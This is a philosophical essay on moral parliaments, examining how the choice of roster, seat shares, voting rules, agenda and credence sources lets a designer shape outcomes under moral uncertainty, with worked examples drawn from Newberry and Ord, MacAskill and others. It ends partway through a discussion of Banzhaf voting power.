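# Moral Parliaments: Who Controls the Seats, the Agenda and the Voting Rules

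## What a moral parliament is and what it leaves undecided

A moral parliament is a method for deciding what to do when one is unsure which moral theory is correct. The decision-maker imagines an assembly in which each theory she takes seriously has delegates in proportion to how likely she thinks it is to be true. The delegates bargain, then vote, and she does what the assembly decides. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the idea in 2006 and developed it with his colleague Toby Ord. *Moral uncertainty* (Bostrom, 2009) sketches it informally on the blog Overcoming Bias. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021), a technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, sets it out at length.

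### Moral uncertainty and the rival rules

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which moral theory is correct, rather than about the facts. In Newberry and Ord's example, a woman called Kira is ordering dinner and can have pork pie, linguine with clams, or lentil curry. She could know everything about how the animals lived and died and still not know whether a pig's suffering counts morally.

She divides her belief among four moral theories. Under Human Welfare (40%), only human welfare matters. Under Vertebrate Welfare (30%), pigs matter too, but the welfare of clams is negligible. Under Animal Welfare (10%), clams matter as well. No Pork (20%) is a flat prohibition on eating pork. Each percentage is her credence in that theory, meaning her degree of belief in it on a scale from 0 to 1.

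The other basic term is choiceworthiness, which means how strongly a theory favours an option. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) allow it to be either a ranking or a number, since some theories only rank options, while others also specify how much better one is than another. They normally count an option as permissible on a theory when no available option ranks higher. The scores below are invented but consistent with everything Newberry and Ord stipulate about Kira's case, so the top score in each column marks what that theory permits.

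| Option | Human Welfare (0.4) | Vertebrate Welfare (0.3) | Animal Welfare (0.1) | No Pork (0.2) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pork pie | 10 | −100 | −100 | −100 | −56 |
| Linguine with clams | 8 | 8 | −60 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Lentil curry | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 4.8 |

Under My Favourite Theory, people follow the single theory in which they have the highest credence, so Kira chooses the pork pie. The problem is that the answer depends on how theories are divided. If Kira has 9% credence in each of ten versions of utilitarianism and 10% in egoism, the rule selects egoism, even though Kira is 90% sure that some form of utilitarianism is right.

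My Favourite Option means choosing the option most likely to be permissible. Here that is the linguine, which has a 50% chance of being permissible because Vertebrate Welfare and No Pork both permit it. This rule ignores stakes, so a mild preference about flavour weighs as much as an absolute prohibition.

Maximise Expected Choiceworthiness (MEC) is the rule of choosing the option with the highest credence-weighted average choiceworthiness, shown in the last column of the table. Here that is the curry. The averages are meaningful only if a point on one theory is worth a known amount on another. Claims that a given difference matters more on one theory than on another are called intertheoretic comparisons, and philosophers have no agreed way of making them. In Kira's case, dividing every Animal Welfare score by five preserves the proportions within that theory, but the linguine then wins by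 4.4 to 4.32. Nothing in Animal Welfare itself determines which set of scores is right. One response is normalisation, which rescales the theories' scores so that each has, say, the same range or variance, though Newberry and Ord note that this has its own problems.

MEC also invites fanaticism, in which a theory with tiny credence controls a decision because it assigns enormous stakes to it. Newberry and Ord imagine a theory on which killing any animal, including any insect, is as bad as killing a human being. At a credence of one in a million, a stake of ten million points adds ten points to the average, which is more than the curry's 5.2-point lead in the table.

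### The proposal

In Bostrom's version, a person assigns a probability to each of a set of mutually exclusive moral theories, and each theory gets delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain with one another for support on various issues, the parliament votes, and the person acts on the result. The delegates behave as if each action's chance of being chosen were equal to its share of the votes, so a theory with 51% of the seats does not have total power. Unknown to them, the action with the most votes always wins.

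Bostrom's example is a person with 10% credence in total utilitarianism and 90% in egoism. Her parliament would mostly serve her own satisfaction, but the utilitarian delegates could give way on most issues in return for getting their way on the one or two they care about most. She might donate part of her income to research on existential risk and otherwise live selfishly. Bostrom called the model "a kind of metaphor" and "a bit under-determined", and asked his readers for improvements.

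Newberry and Ord turned the metaphor into a definition, under which an option is appropriate for a person if and only if her moral parliament endorses it. Each delegate is an imagined representative who votes and bargains only for one moral theory. Kira's parliament has 100 delegates, with 40 for Human Welfare, 30 for Vertebrate Welfare, 10 for Animal Welfare and 20 for No Pork. Newberry and Ord expect it to settle on the lentil curry, because 60 delegates strongly oppose pork, 10 strongly oppose clams, and none strongly oppose lentils.

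They offer this as a reasonable assessment, not a derivation, and the support for it is fairly weak. Human Welfare and Vertebrate Welfare both rank the linguine above the curry, and together they hold 70 seats. The No Pork delegates have no preference between the two dishes. So the curry wins only if seventy delegates give way to ten, and it is unclear what the ten could offer in exchange when the only decision is about one dinner. They might well succeed if other decisions were being made at the same time, a possibility the example leaves open.

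### Why the idea attracted people

The parliament's main attraction is that it seems to avoid the objections to the other rules. Splitting utilitarianism into ten versions makes no difference if the same ninety delegates vote the same way. Nobody has to decide how many points of clam welfare equal a point of human pleasure, because a theory's power comes from its number of delegates. This also limits fanaticism, since delegates who regard everything as a catastrophe have no more votes than anyone else, and if they use their bargaining power on one issue, they have less for the next. Stakes still matter, but only through how each group chooses to use its votes and bargaining power.

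Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, tested these claims on a precise model in which the theories are parties to a bargain. The model indeed needs no intertheoretic comparisons of units, and its results don't depend on how one divides theories into variants. But it resists fanaticism only somewhat better than MEC does. A theory with very low credence can still determine the outcome if the assumed consequence of failing to agree is far worse for the other theories than for it.

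The other selling point of a parliament, that it can compromise, is more contentious. Suppose option A scores 10 on one theory and 0 on another, option B scores 0 and 10, and option C scores 4 on both. MEC can never choose C, because either A or B has a higher weighted average whatever the credences and whatever the exchange rate between the theories. Newberry and Ord have a strong intuition that something like C is often the right choice when A and B are each barely conscionable on one of the theories, and they think a parliament can find it.

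The obvious reply is to toss a fair coin between A and B, which gives each theory an expected score of 5 and so beats C on both. If the delegates evaluate gambles by their expected choiceworthiness, and may propose lotteries, they should prefer the coin. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt found the same thing in their model with a donor torn between poverty relief and animal welfare. The model can justify splitting his budget, but it equally justifies staking the whole sum on a suitably weighted coin, and they doubt that people who want to split would accept that. They tentatively conclude that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of MEC. This applies to one formal model, and a parliament with other rules might do better, but the general idea of a parliament is too loosely specified to tell.

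### What the proposal leaves open

Newberry and Ord describe the moral parliament as a family of possible solutions, and suggest that finding a fully specified and acceptable version may be roughly as hard as solving the problem of ideal governance. Political theorists have not agreed on a best parliament that moral philosophers could adopt. Newberry and Ord start by taking the credences and the options as given, as the rival rules do, and treat the parliament as if it came into existence mid-session.

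They also point out that each of the rival rules is itself a parliament with particular procedures, which makes the looseness more serious than it first appears. My Favourite Theory is a parliament in which the largest party has absolute power. My Favourite Option is approval voting, in which delegates may vote for as many options as they find acceptable, with no deals and no strategic voting. MEC is range voting, in which delegates score every option and the highest total wins, again without deals. Applied to Kira, with the same delegates in the same numbers, these procedures select pork pie, linguine and (on the scores above) curry respectively, so every dish on the menu can win under some procedure that has a respectable philosophical defence.

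So the person who fixes the procedures has a good deal of influence, at least in cases like this one. The name for that person here is the designer: whoever fixes the roster, seats, agenda, voting rule and trading rules. The choices are these:

- The roster, meaning the list of moral theories that are given any seats. Kira's has four. Strike Animal Welfare from it and no delegate remains who cares about the clams.
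- The seats. A theory's seat share is the fraction of all delegates who represent it, and the proposal sets this equal to its credence, which only moves the question to where the credences come from. MacAskill and colleagues stay neutral even on whether the relevant credences are the ones a person actually has or the ones she ought to have.
- The voting rule. Newberry and Ord tentatively favour proportional chances voting, which gives each option a chance of winning equal to its share of the votes.
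- The agenda. A motion is one question put to the vote, with its list of options, and the agenda is which motions are put, with which options, in what order and in what bundles. Kira could convene her parliament for one meal, for all her dinners, or once for every choice in her life. Newberry and Ord would leave this to common sense.
- Trading, and what follows if it fails. Vote trading is an exchange of support on one motion for support on another. The disagreement point is what is assumed to happen if the delegates reach no deal. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt observe that moral theories do not literally negotiate, so there is no obvious fact about what would happen if talks broke down, and somebody has to stipulate it.
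- Amendment, or who may change any of the above, and when. Newberry and Ord list the repeal of earlier decisions among the questions that still need work.

### Three kinds of user

How much it matters who makes these choices depends on whom the parliament decides for.

When Kira weighs her own credences, she draws up the roster, supplies the credences and carries out the result herself. If she gives Human Welfare 60% because she wants the pork pie, the seats no longer match her beliefs, and the verdict is worthless to her as advice. The pig may suffer, as it would from any other self-serving reasoning, but she has deceived only herself and overruled nobody else's judgement. Most rigging of this kind is probably unintentional. MacAskill and colleagues list vested interests, upbringing and peer influence among the biases that shape people's moral views, typically without their noticing. They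 also cite psychological research in which people who claimed to be 98% certain of something were wrong about 30% of the time.

A group can also face moral uncertainty. MacAskill and colleagues give the example of a government that must decide on a carbon tax and does not know how to weigh future people against present ones. If its members are all unsure in the same way, the group resembles one uncertain person. More often, some members are confident of one answer and others of another, and the seats then represent people. Suppose three members of a committee of five have 60% credence in one theory and 40% in a second, while the other two are certain of the second. If each member gets one seat for her favourite theory, the first theory has a majority of three to two. If the seats are instead divided by the members' average credences, the second theory gets 64% of them. Both methods sound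 fair, but they favour different theories, so the members have reason to disagree about which to use.

Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, insist on distinguishing between combining evaluations across an agent's uncertainty and combining the preferences of many people. They argue that adding up people's preferences cannot replace moral reasoning, because somebody must still decide who has standing, how to measure their views and which procedure to use. Members of a group can at least contest those decisions, but they can also misreport their views or leave. Newberry and Ord concede that the members of a real parliament would eventually see through Bostrom's trick.

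The remaining user is a designer who builds a parliament that decides for others. *Automated Parliaments* proposes that AI delegates for different moral frameworks debate and vote whenever an AI system meets a morally contentious question. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, argue for developing a parliamentary approach to AI alignment. The people affected by such a system's decisions may not have chosen its roster or its credences, and may never see them. In choosing the rules, the designer then exercises power over those people. An honest designer with odd credences imposes them just as effectively as a dishonest one.

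Designers cannot leave these choices to the AI either. Seth Baum argues in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* that they must decide in advance whose ethical views count, how to identify them and how to combine them. Even a setting that looks technical can matter a great deal. *Accounting for Context* (2026) proves that certain rules for combining theories violate the weak Pareto principle when paired with certain ways of adjusting credences to context. A parliament with such a pairing can fail to rank one option below another even when every theory ranks it lower.

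People other than the designer may also influence the result. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, warns that people can manipulate a society's aggregate values to bias the AI systems that follow them. Kira has no such worry about her own parliament, and she can keep her imaginary delegates ignorant of the real voting rule without wronging anyone. The delegates in *Automated Parliaments* also vote believing that proportional chances will decide the outcome. But the people bound by that outcome are real, and they have an interest in knowing which rule applies.

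## Which moral views get a seat

Before assigning seats, a designer has to decide what counts as one theory. If a person gives egoism 10% credence and utilitarianism 90%, My Favourite Theory follows utilitarianism when she lists it once, but egoism when she lists it as ten versions at 9% each. Newberry and Ord think the problem goes beyond this bad verdict, because any theory might turn out to be several. Without an account of what makes something a single theory, the rule has no definite favourite.

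MacAskill and colleagues show how easily the problem arises with the example of Sophie, who can kill one person to save ten. She has 60% credence in hedonistic utilitarianism, which permits the killing, and 40% in a non-consequentialist theory, which forbids it. She then learns that hedonistic utilitarianism comes in two slightly different versions, and gives each of them 30%. Both versions permit the killing, so what she has learned is irrelevant to her choice. My Favourite Theory's recommendation nonetheless switches from killing to refraining.

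### When two theories are one

Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defended My Favourite Theory in 2014, answered with a rule for counting theories. Two theories are versions of the same theory if and only if you are certain you will never face a situation in which they prescribe different things. Sophie's two utilitarianisms then count as one if she is certain they will prescribe the same thing in every choice she ever faces.

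MacAskill and colleagues object that Gustafsson and Torpman's test counts versions of a theory separately even if they would disagree only in a few very rare cases. In their example, Tracy has 2% credence in utilitarianism and 98% in prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. She doesn't know exactly how much more, so her 98% is spread over 98 versions at 1% each. She must choose between a larger total benefit, unequally distributed, and a slightly smaller one, equally distributed. Every version of prioritarianism favours the equal distribution. But because the test counts each version separately, utilitarianism becomes her favourite theory with 2%, and she has to choose the unequal distribution, which she is 98% sure is wrong.

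Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, replies that the objection must rest on one of two assumptions. The first is that Tracy should do whatever is most likely to be right. This rule, called My Favourite Option, is open to value pumps, which are sequences of choices that the rule approves at each step but that leave a person worse off than when she started. The second is that the 98 versions belong together. If they do, there is a non-arbitrary way to group theories, and My Favourite Theory can use it. Gustafsson adds that arbitrariness is a defect in a moral theory, so a bias against theories that contain an arbitrary number may be justified.

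The last point is weak, because Tracy has presumably already taken the arbitrariness into account and is still 98% confident. The dilemma is better, but it gives a designer little help, because even if the versions do belong together, she still has no principle for establishing that. Gustafsson and Torpman's own test also makes the number of theories depend on what a person expects to encounter. Kira's Vertebrate Welfare and Animal Welfare disagree only about creatures such as clams. If Kira became certain that none of her choices would ever affect such a creature, the two would merge into a single theory with 40%, the same as Human Welfare, even though her moral views had not changed.

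Gustafsson has since given up My Favourite Theory for a different reason. Suppose a person has 50% credence in each of two theories and expects news that will raise her credence in one of them to 60%, though she doesn't know which. She will then choose between an option worth 5 on the newly favoured theory and 1 on the other, and an option worth 4 on both. If she follows My Favourite Theory, she will take the first option whatever the news is. She can work out in advance that this policy is worse on both theories, because its expected value is 3.4 on each, while always taking the second option is worth 4 on each.

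### Clones of theories and clones of options

Delegates in a moral parliament can vote as individuals, so the parliament might seem to need no rule for counting theories. Newberry and Ord therefore expect it to be unaffected by clones, meaning that replacing a theory with several duplicates or near-duplicates that split its credence never changes what the parliament decides.

Voting theorists use the name "independence of clones" for a different condition. *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules* (Tideman 1987) used it for a generalised protection against vote splitting, a defect of plurality voting in which two similar candidates divide their supporters and a third wins. Tideman's clones are candidates whom every voter ranks next to each other. In a moral parliament the candidates are the options and the voters are the delegates, so his condition concerns duplicate options,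 whereas Newberry and Ord's claim concerns duplicate theories.

A rule can satisfy either condition and fail the other. Under the Borda rule, which MacAskill and colleagues favour for theories that only rank options, an option gets a point for each option a theory ranks below it and loses a point for each one ranked above it. The rule weights these points by the credence in each theory and adds them up. Dividing a theory into variants with the same ranking leaves every total unchanged, but dividing an option can change the totals.

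MacAskill and colleagues give the example of a runaway train, with three options: do nothing, flick a switch that diverts the train towards one person, or push a large man in front of it. With 40% credence in utilitarianism and 30% in each of two Kantian theories, flicking the switch beats doing nothing by 50 points to 40 under the Borda rule. If the switch can go left or right, with the same effect, doing nothing wins by 60 to 50. Unlike the Borda rule, My Favourite Theory is unaffected by a second way to flick the switch but is affected by a second version of utilitarianism. MacAskill and colleagues repair the Borda rule by giving each option a size, which is shared among the new options when that option is split. They see no similar repair for My Favourite Theory.

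Newberry and Ord make their claim only for varieties of utilitarianism that have the same views on the choice at hand, and it holds for those. But most real variants disagree about something, and then the claim can fail. In an invented parliament that votes by plurality and allows no deals, 40 delegates back option X. The other 60 belong to a family of views that prefer both Y and Z to X, but 35 of them like Y best and 25 like Z best. If the designer lists the family as one view that votes as a bloc for Y, Y wins by 60 to 40. If she lists it as two views, X wins with 40 votes against 35 and 25. Letting delegates vote as individuals doesn't help here, because the 60 would still split between Y and Z.

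Newberry and Ord's preferred procedure, in which the delegates expect proportional chances but the designer applies plurality, removes much of the reason to make a deal that would stop X. The 25 delegates who favour Z would rather have Y than X, but they think X has a 40% chance whether or not they join the 35 who favour Y. A vote for Z therefore never looks wasted to them, and X wins. The 35 could offer them favours on another motion in return for their votes, but they would offer only what it is worth to them to get Y instead of Z, when the deal would actually decide whether Y or X wins.

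Other procedures avoid this. In head-to-head votes, Y and Z each beat X by 60 to 40 even if the designer lists the family as two views. If the forty who prefer X also rank Y and Z next to each other, any rule that meets Tideman's condition will keep X from winning. Nash bargaining is also immune to clones of theories, for reasons better discussed with vote trading. How much a designer gains by splitting or merging views therefore depends heavily on the voting rule she chooses.

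### Striking a view from the roster

Leaving a view out can be more effective than splitting it. Suppose the only options are X and Y. Delegates for one view hold 45 seats and prefer X, delegates for a second hold 40 and prefer Y, and delegates for a third hold 15 and also prefer Y. Y wins by 55 to 45. If the designer removes the third view and divides its seats between the other two in proportion to their size, the first view's share rises to 45/85, or 52.9%, and X wins.

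In this case, rescaling gives just over half of the vacated seats to the side that the removed delegates opposed, even though it looks neutral because it preserves the ratio between the surviving views. If the designer had instead given those seats to the view closest to the removed one, Y would have won 55 to 45, as before.

In a two-option majority vote, striking a view reverses the result only if its delegates voted with the winning side and held more seats than the winning margin. Here the third view's delegates held 15 seats and the margin was 10. Striking a view with two seats can change the result only when the vote is nearly tied. Under proportional chances voting, striking the third view only lowers Y's chance of winning from 55% to 47.1%.

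The most common reason for excluding a view is that it has negligible credence. In a parliament of 100, a view with 0.3% would be entitled to about a third of a delegate. Newberry and Ord point out that one can enlarge the parliament until the fractions disappear, so low credence alone is no reason to exclude a view. Users of MEC have a stronger reason to set a threshold, partly because of fanaticism and partly because of incomparability. Some theories hold that a great many options are incomparable. On one understanding of MEC, even a minute credence in such a theory makes all options incomparable in every decision, whereas in a parliament the theory gets a delegate or two at most.

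The objection to a threshold is that small credences add up. If Tracy excluded every theory below 1.5%, she would lose all 98 versions of prioritarianism, and utilitarianism, with its 2%, would hold every seat. To avoid this, she would have to group the versions before applying the threshold, and nobody has given her a principle for grouping them.

Excluding views for incoherence seems safer, since a view that both requires and forbids the same act gives its delegates no guidance on how to vote. But stricter tests of coherence can exclude views that many people hold. The axioms of expected utility theory, for example, are standard consistency conditions for choices involving risk. MacAskill and colleagues observe that these axioms sometimes conflict with common-sense intuition, so non-consequentialist theories designed to fit common sense may violate them. A designer who required the axioms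 could therefore exclude much of common-sense morality without arguing against it. Requiring consistency is also hard to justify when the parliament's own choices may be inconsistent. Newberry and Ord concede that theirs can choose A over B, B over C and C over A.

A designer may also deny that a view is a moral theory at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Theory* (2022) notes that philosophers disagree a good deal about what a moral theory is. Part of the disagreement is over where morality ends and other practical concerns begin. If a designer decides that egoism is a theory of self-interest and doesn't belong in a moral parliament, the utilitarian delegates in Bostrom's example go from a tenth of the seats to all of them.

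Some views are abhorrent, such as the view that the suffering of a particular race doesn't matter. A person deciding alone who excludes such a view risks counting the same consideration twice, because if she finds it abhorrent, she has presumably already given it very little credence. MacAskill and colleagues reply similarly to people who reject MEC as too demanding, arguing that demandingness already affects how much credence a theory deserves. It is also unclear whose abhorrence should count. MacAskill and colleagues describe John, who is evenly split between a pro-choice view and a radical pro-life view that permits sabotaging abortion clinics. Committed supporters of each view might well want the other excluded.

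The case for exclusion is stronger when the parliament decides for others, because any concession to the view would then harm the people its adherents despise. Even so, the designer could forbid particular options and let the view keep its seats. That would protect those people from the worst outcomes, but not from whatever the view's delegates obtained by trading votes.

### Turning a theory into a delegate

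Some moral views do not rank every option, and a designer may exclude them for that reason. When MacAskill and colleagues apply voting rules to moral uncertainty, they consider only theories that do. Excluding all other theories from a moral parliament seems too harsh. A theory might treat liberty and welfare as incomparable and still reject an option that is worse for both, but if the theory were excluded, it would have no delegate to vote against that option.

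If an incomplete theory keeps its seats, somebody has to decide what its delegates do when the theory can't compare two options. Incomparable options are different from tied ones. Any small improvement to one of two tied options makes it the better option, but incomparable options may stay incomparable after such an improvement. A delegate would therefore trade her vote on a tie for a small concession, but she has no such reason to trade it when the options are incomparable.

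How a parliament treats gaps in a view can affect the result even without trading. Newberry and Ord specify only that No Pork forbids pork. Suppose Kira's delegates choose between linguine and curry by proportional chances voting. The curry has a 12.5% chance if the twenty No Pork delegates abstain and a 20% chance if they split evenly.

For theories that do rank every option, the designer must choose whether to record rankings or numbers. MacAskill and colleagues give the example of a person who divides her credence equally between two theories. The first scores options A, B and C at 10, 9 and 0, and the second scores them at 0, 90 and 100. B is nearly the best option on both. If the delegates have only rankings, one ranks the options A, B, C and the other ranks them C, B, A. The Borda rule then scores all three equally, because the rankings don't record how close B is to the top on each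 theory. If the designer instead rescales each theory so that its worst option scores 0 and its best scores 1, B averages 0.9, while A and C each average 0.5.

Representing a moral view with numbers can also add information that the view doesn't contain. As MacAskill and colleagues read Kant, murder is worse than lying and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but it makes no sense to ask whether the first gap is bigger than the second. A designer who assigns a number to each of the three acts also sets the relative size of the two gaps.

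Absolute prohibitions are the most awkward case, especially under proportional chances voting, which settles any split vote by lottery. If the ban on pork is truly absolute, a No Pork delegate might reject even a 1% greater chance of pork, whatever concessions she was offered on other issues, and would use up all her bargaining power on avoiding tiny risks. If the designer instead scores pork at −100 and everything else at 0, the delegate will accept that 1% for anything worth more than one point. At −10,000, she will need more than a hundred points. The moral view itself doesn't determine which score to use. Setting every theory's worst option to 0 and its best to 1 avoids the choice, but it makes one delegate's absolute prohibition count for no more than another's preference about dinner.

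Even a moral theory stated in numbers can leave open the number that decides a vote. MacAskill and colleagues illustrate prioritarianism with a curve on which a life's value is the square root of its length in years. On that curve, nine more years add 1 point for a 16-year-old and about 0.54 for a 64-year-old. If a drug could give nine more years to either one 16-year-old or each of two 64-year-olds, the prioritarian delegate would vote for the older pair. With a logarithm in place of the square root, which is no less prioritarian, the same delegate would vote for the 16-year-old by 0.45 to 0.26. The designer who picks the curve therefore decides the delegate's vote, perhaps without realising it. Designers make the same sort of choice when they enter worldview scores in the parliament tool built by the research organisation Rethink Priorities.

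### Animals and future people

The seats belong to theories, so animals and future people count only through delegates whose theories value them. In Kira's parliament, forty of the hundred delegates, those for Vertebrate Welfare and Animal Welfare, care about the pig's welfare. The twenty for No Pork also oppose the pie, but their rule would forbid it even if the pig had never felt anything. Only ten delegates care about the clams. That number would stay the same if the dish contained a thousand clams, although those delegates would presumably bargain harder. Similarly, if a government gives seats only to theories that value just the present generation, no delegate will object to harming the next one, however many people it affects.

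Reserving seats for pigs, or for the unborn, would change what the parliament is for. Kira has 40% credence that only human welfare matters, and she convened the parliament because she was uncertain about this. Seats for pigs would treat the question as settled. They would also count pigs' interests twice, since the Animal Welfare delegates already represent them.

This answer is satisfactory for Kira, who can change how pigs are represented by changing her mind about them. It is less satisfactory for beings subject to a roster that someone else has written. Whoever writes the rules has to decide whether those beings have standing in their own right.

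### Theories nobody has formulated

Even a designer who excludes nothing will have an incomplete roster. Anyone who thinks moral philosophy can still make progress should have some credence that nobody has written down the correct theory yet. MacAskill and colleagues allow the theories in their framework to be only partly specified, so a roster could include an entry such as "some other non-consequentialist view", although it would be difficult to tell its delegates how to vote.

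Suppose the fifteen seats in the exclusion example belong to unformulated theories, with 45 delegates for X and 40 for Y as before. If the designer ignores those seats and rescales the rest, X wins with 52.9%. If she assumes they would split evenly between X and Y, X wins with 52.5%. Y wins only if more than ten of the fifteen would support it. If she has no idea what the missing theories contain, an even split is a reasonable guess, and leaving them out does little harm.

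However, if she believes that moral progress has mostly consisted of extending concern to more beings, she might expect the missing theories to do the same and assign nearly all fifteen seats to the side that protects animals. The inference isn't foolish, but it lets her allocate those seats based on a hunch about theories that nobody can examine.

Alternatively, she could leave the seats vacant and require 51 of the full hundred votes for anything irreversible. Neither X nor Y could then pass with only its own delegates' support, and a later, better-informed parliament could still make the decision. But this rule favours whatever happens in the meantime. While a government delays deciding on a carbon tax, for example, emissions continue, and some of their effects are irreversible too.

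## How many seats each view gets

Once the designer has chosen the theories, she needs a credence for each one, since the credences determine the seats. MacAskill and colleagues argue that people should be at least reasonably unsure of their moral views, but don't discuss how much credence any particular theory deserves. A designer could rely on one person's judgement, survey philosophers or the public, or estimate what those groups think without asking them.

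### Where the credences come from

Kira's numbers come from her own judgement, which suits a parliament that exists to advise her and lets her use every argument she knows. But nobody checks that judgement, and a figure like 40% may be more exact than her real opinion. MacAskill and colleagues think their approach would work just as well with imprecise credences, but a parliament that decides by majority would have more trouble with them. If Kira can say only that her credence in a theory is between 48% and 53%, she can't tell whether its delegates have a majority.

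*Survey Results*, from the 2020 survey by PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical research, is the obvious source for philosophers' views. Of the 1,741 people who answered the question on normative ethics, 36.99% accepted or leaned towards virtue ethics (which starts from good character), 32.05% towards deontology (which judges acts by duties and prohibitions), and 30.56% towards consequentialism (which judges acts by their results). Respondents could endorse more than one view. If one counts only those who endorsed a single view, virtue ethics still leads with 25.04%, but consequentialism overtakes deontology, by 21.42% to 19.70%.

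The table rescales both sets of figures to 100 seats. The last row gives the credences of an invented person who strongly favours consequentialism.

| Source of the credences | Deontology | Consequentialism | Virtue ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers, counting every endorsement | 32 | 31 | 37 |
| Philosophers, counting single endorsements only | 30 | 32 | 38 |
| One person's own judgement | 25 | 60 | 15 |

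Suppose the motion is to push a man off a bridge to save five people from a trolley, and only the consequentialist delegates vote for it. The parliament in the last row passes the motion by 60 to 40. The philosophers' parliament rejects it by 69 to 31 or 68 to 32, depending on how the designer counts endorsements.

The survey also included this case, and only 21.95% of respondents favoured pushing. So at least a quarter of those who endorsed consequentialism did not endorse the act their delegates would vote for. Rescaling the single endorsements to total 100% also leaves out the 33.83% of respondents whom PhilPapers classed as "other", a group that must include everyone who endorsed a combination of views. If the designer gave this group its own delegates, they would form the largest party, with 34 seats, but would have no common instructions.

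The source of the seat shares matters in Kira's case too. Her delegates would vote 60 to 40 that eating the pork pie is wrong. Among PhilPapers respondents who chose a single answer from the list, about 54% thought eating animals in ordinary circumstances was permissible and 46% thought it was not. With seats in those proportions, the vote would go the other way.

The results of a survey of philosophers depend on who designs it and who replies. PhilPapers acknowledged that its first survey, in 2009, was biased towards the designers' interests, and reported complaints that it neglected non-analytic traditions. Bourget and Chalmers report in *On the Results of the PhilPapers Surveys* that 47% of the philosophers in the target group responded. They considered this a high rate, but warned that respondents might be disproportionately young, analytic or sympathetic to the editors' own views.

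Allocating seats by the public's views is harder, because most people don't think of themselves as supporters of a moral theory. The BBC's *What Do We Think Is Right And Wrong* (2019) covers 3,655 UK adults, but its questions are about areas of life such as relationships, work and immigration, so a designer would have to infer the theories from the answers. *Surveying Ethics* (2022) takes a more direct approach, with a questionnaire that measures how far laypeople favour the precepts of virtue ethics, deontology and consequentialism. It was tested on American college students and paid online respondents.

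The method of asking can change the result even when the respondents are the same. Dinkel and Lingwall (2026), in *Legality and the Ethical Frameworks of U.S. Workers*, surveyed almost 1,000 people. When respondents ranked the considerations directly, they put legality first and company values such as fairness and transparency second, well ahead of good consequences, a universalisability test and company profit. They also chose repeatedly between randomly generated sets of considerations. Legality again had the strongest effect and profit the weakest, but company values no longer stood clearly apart from the rest. Although legality came first both times, nobody lists it among the moral theories to be given seats. If company values stand in for virtue ethics, as they do in this study, the ranking would give virtue ethics a large lead in seats, while the choices might give it no clear lead.

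Assigning each person to one theory may be a mistake. *Deciphering moral intuition* (Dubljević, Sattler and Racine, 2018) defends a model in which people judge the agent's character, the deed and its consequences at the same time. The scale in *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* separates two sides of utilitarian thinking, a willingness to harm some people for the sake of others and an impartial concern for everyone's good. The designer has to decide how much someone with only the impartial concern should count towards utilitarianism's seats. Many of the opinions may also be unconsidered. In an online discussion of *The psychology of population ethics*, one of the researchers advised caution about basing policy on laypeople's intuitions, because most people had never thought about the questions.

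A designer who estimates people's views instead of surveying them will probably get them wrong, even if she belongs to the group. When Bourget and Chalmers surveyed philosophers in 2009, they also asked philosophers to predict the results. On many questions, the average prediction among philosophers at leading departments was off by 20 percentage points or more. They expected consequentialism to have more support than deontology among their colleagues, but deontology had more.

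### Popularity and truth

A theory's probability depends on more than its popularity, so a designer can't simply use survey shares as credences. Suppose two theories start out equally likely, and 100 philosophers, judging independently, divide 53 to 47 in favour of the first. The first theory's probability then depends on how good philosophers are at identifying the true theory. If each has a 60% chance of picking it, each vote in the six-vote margin multiplies the odds by 1.5, and the first theory's probability rises to about 92%. If each has a 50% chance, the probability stays at 50%. If their training misleads them and each has only a 40% chance, the probability falls to about 8%.

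The probability would be 53% only if each philosopher were right about 50.5% of the time. If 1,000 philosophers divided in the same proportion, each would have to be right about 50.05% of the time, but a larger survey doesn't make philosophers less reliable. The calculation also assumes that the philosophers formed their views independently. If the 53 all took their view from one influential teacher and the 47 took theirs from another, the designer has two independent opinions rather than a hundred, and they cancel out.

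The share of respondents who favour a view equals the designer's credence in it if she treats every respondent as certain, gives them all equal weight, gives her own opinion none, and averages. But the PhilPapers figures combine people who accept a view with people who merely lean towards it. And a designer who ignores her own opinion can't respond to a good argument until it has persuaded other people.

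There is some reason to doubt that philosophers are reliable on this question. In an article on metaphilosophy, David Chalmers assesses philosophy's progress by convergence to the truth on the big questions. There isn't much convergence in normative ethics. Whichever of the three theories is true, at least 63% of respondents to the PhilPapers survey did not endorse it.

Popularity might also matter for reasons of fairness. Jazon Szabo and Sanjay Modgil, in *Accounting for Context*, treat credence as a proxy for the proportion of a group who favour a theory, though they allow that it can also express one individual's confidence. If seats represent people, nobody has to show that the majority is probably right. But then it makes more sense to survey the public, who will live with the decisions, than professional philosophers, unless the parliament makes decisions only for philosophers. Surveying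 philosophers makes sense if their opinions are evidence about morality. A designer who combines the two surveys needs to explain what the resulting number measures.

### Seats are not power

A theory with 40% of the seats may not have 40% of the power, even if no one disputes the credences. The Banzhaf index measures voting power by counting swings. A party has a swing in each winning coalition (a set of parties that vote together) that would lose without it. The party's index is its share of all parties' swings. In what follows, each theory's delegates vote as a bloc, and a coalition needs 51 of the 100 votes to win.

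Suppose theories A, B and C have 50, 49 and 1 seats. The winning coalitions are AB, AC and ABC. Both members have a swing in AB and in AC, but only A has one in ABC, since that coalition would still win without B or without C. A therefore has three of the five swings (60%) and B and C have one each (20%), so C has as much power with one delegate as B has with 49.

| Seats (A, B, C) | Winning coalitions | Swings (A, B, C) | Banzhaf index (A, B, C) |
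|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 49, 1 | AB, AC, ABC | 3, 1, 1 | 60%, 20%, 20% |
| 45, 40, 15 | AB, AC, BC, ABC | 2, 2, 2 | 33.3% each |
| 51, 34, 15 | A, AB, AC, ABC | 4, 0, 0 | 100%, 0%, 0% |

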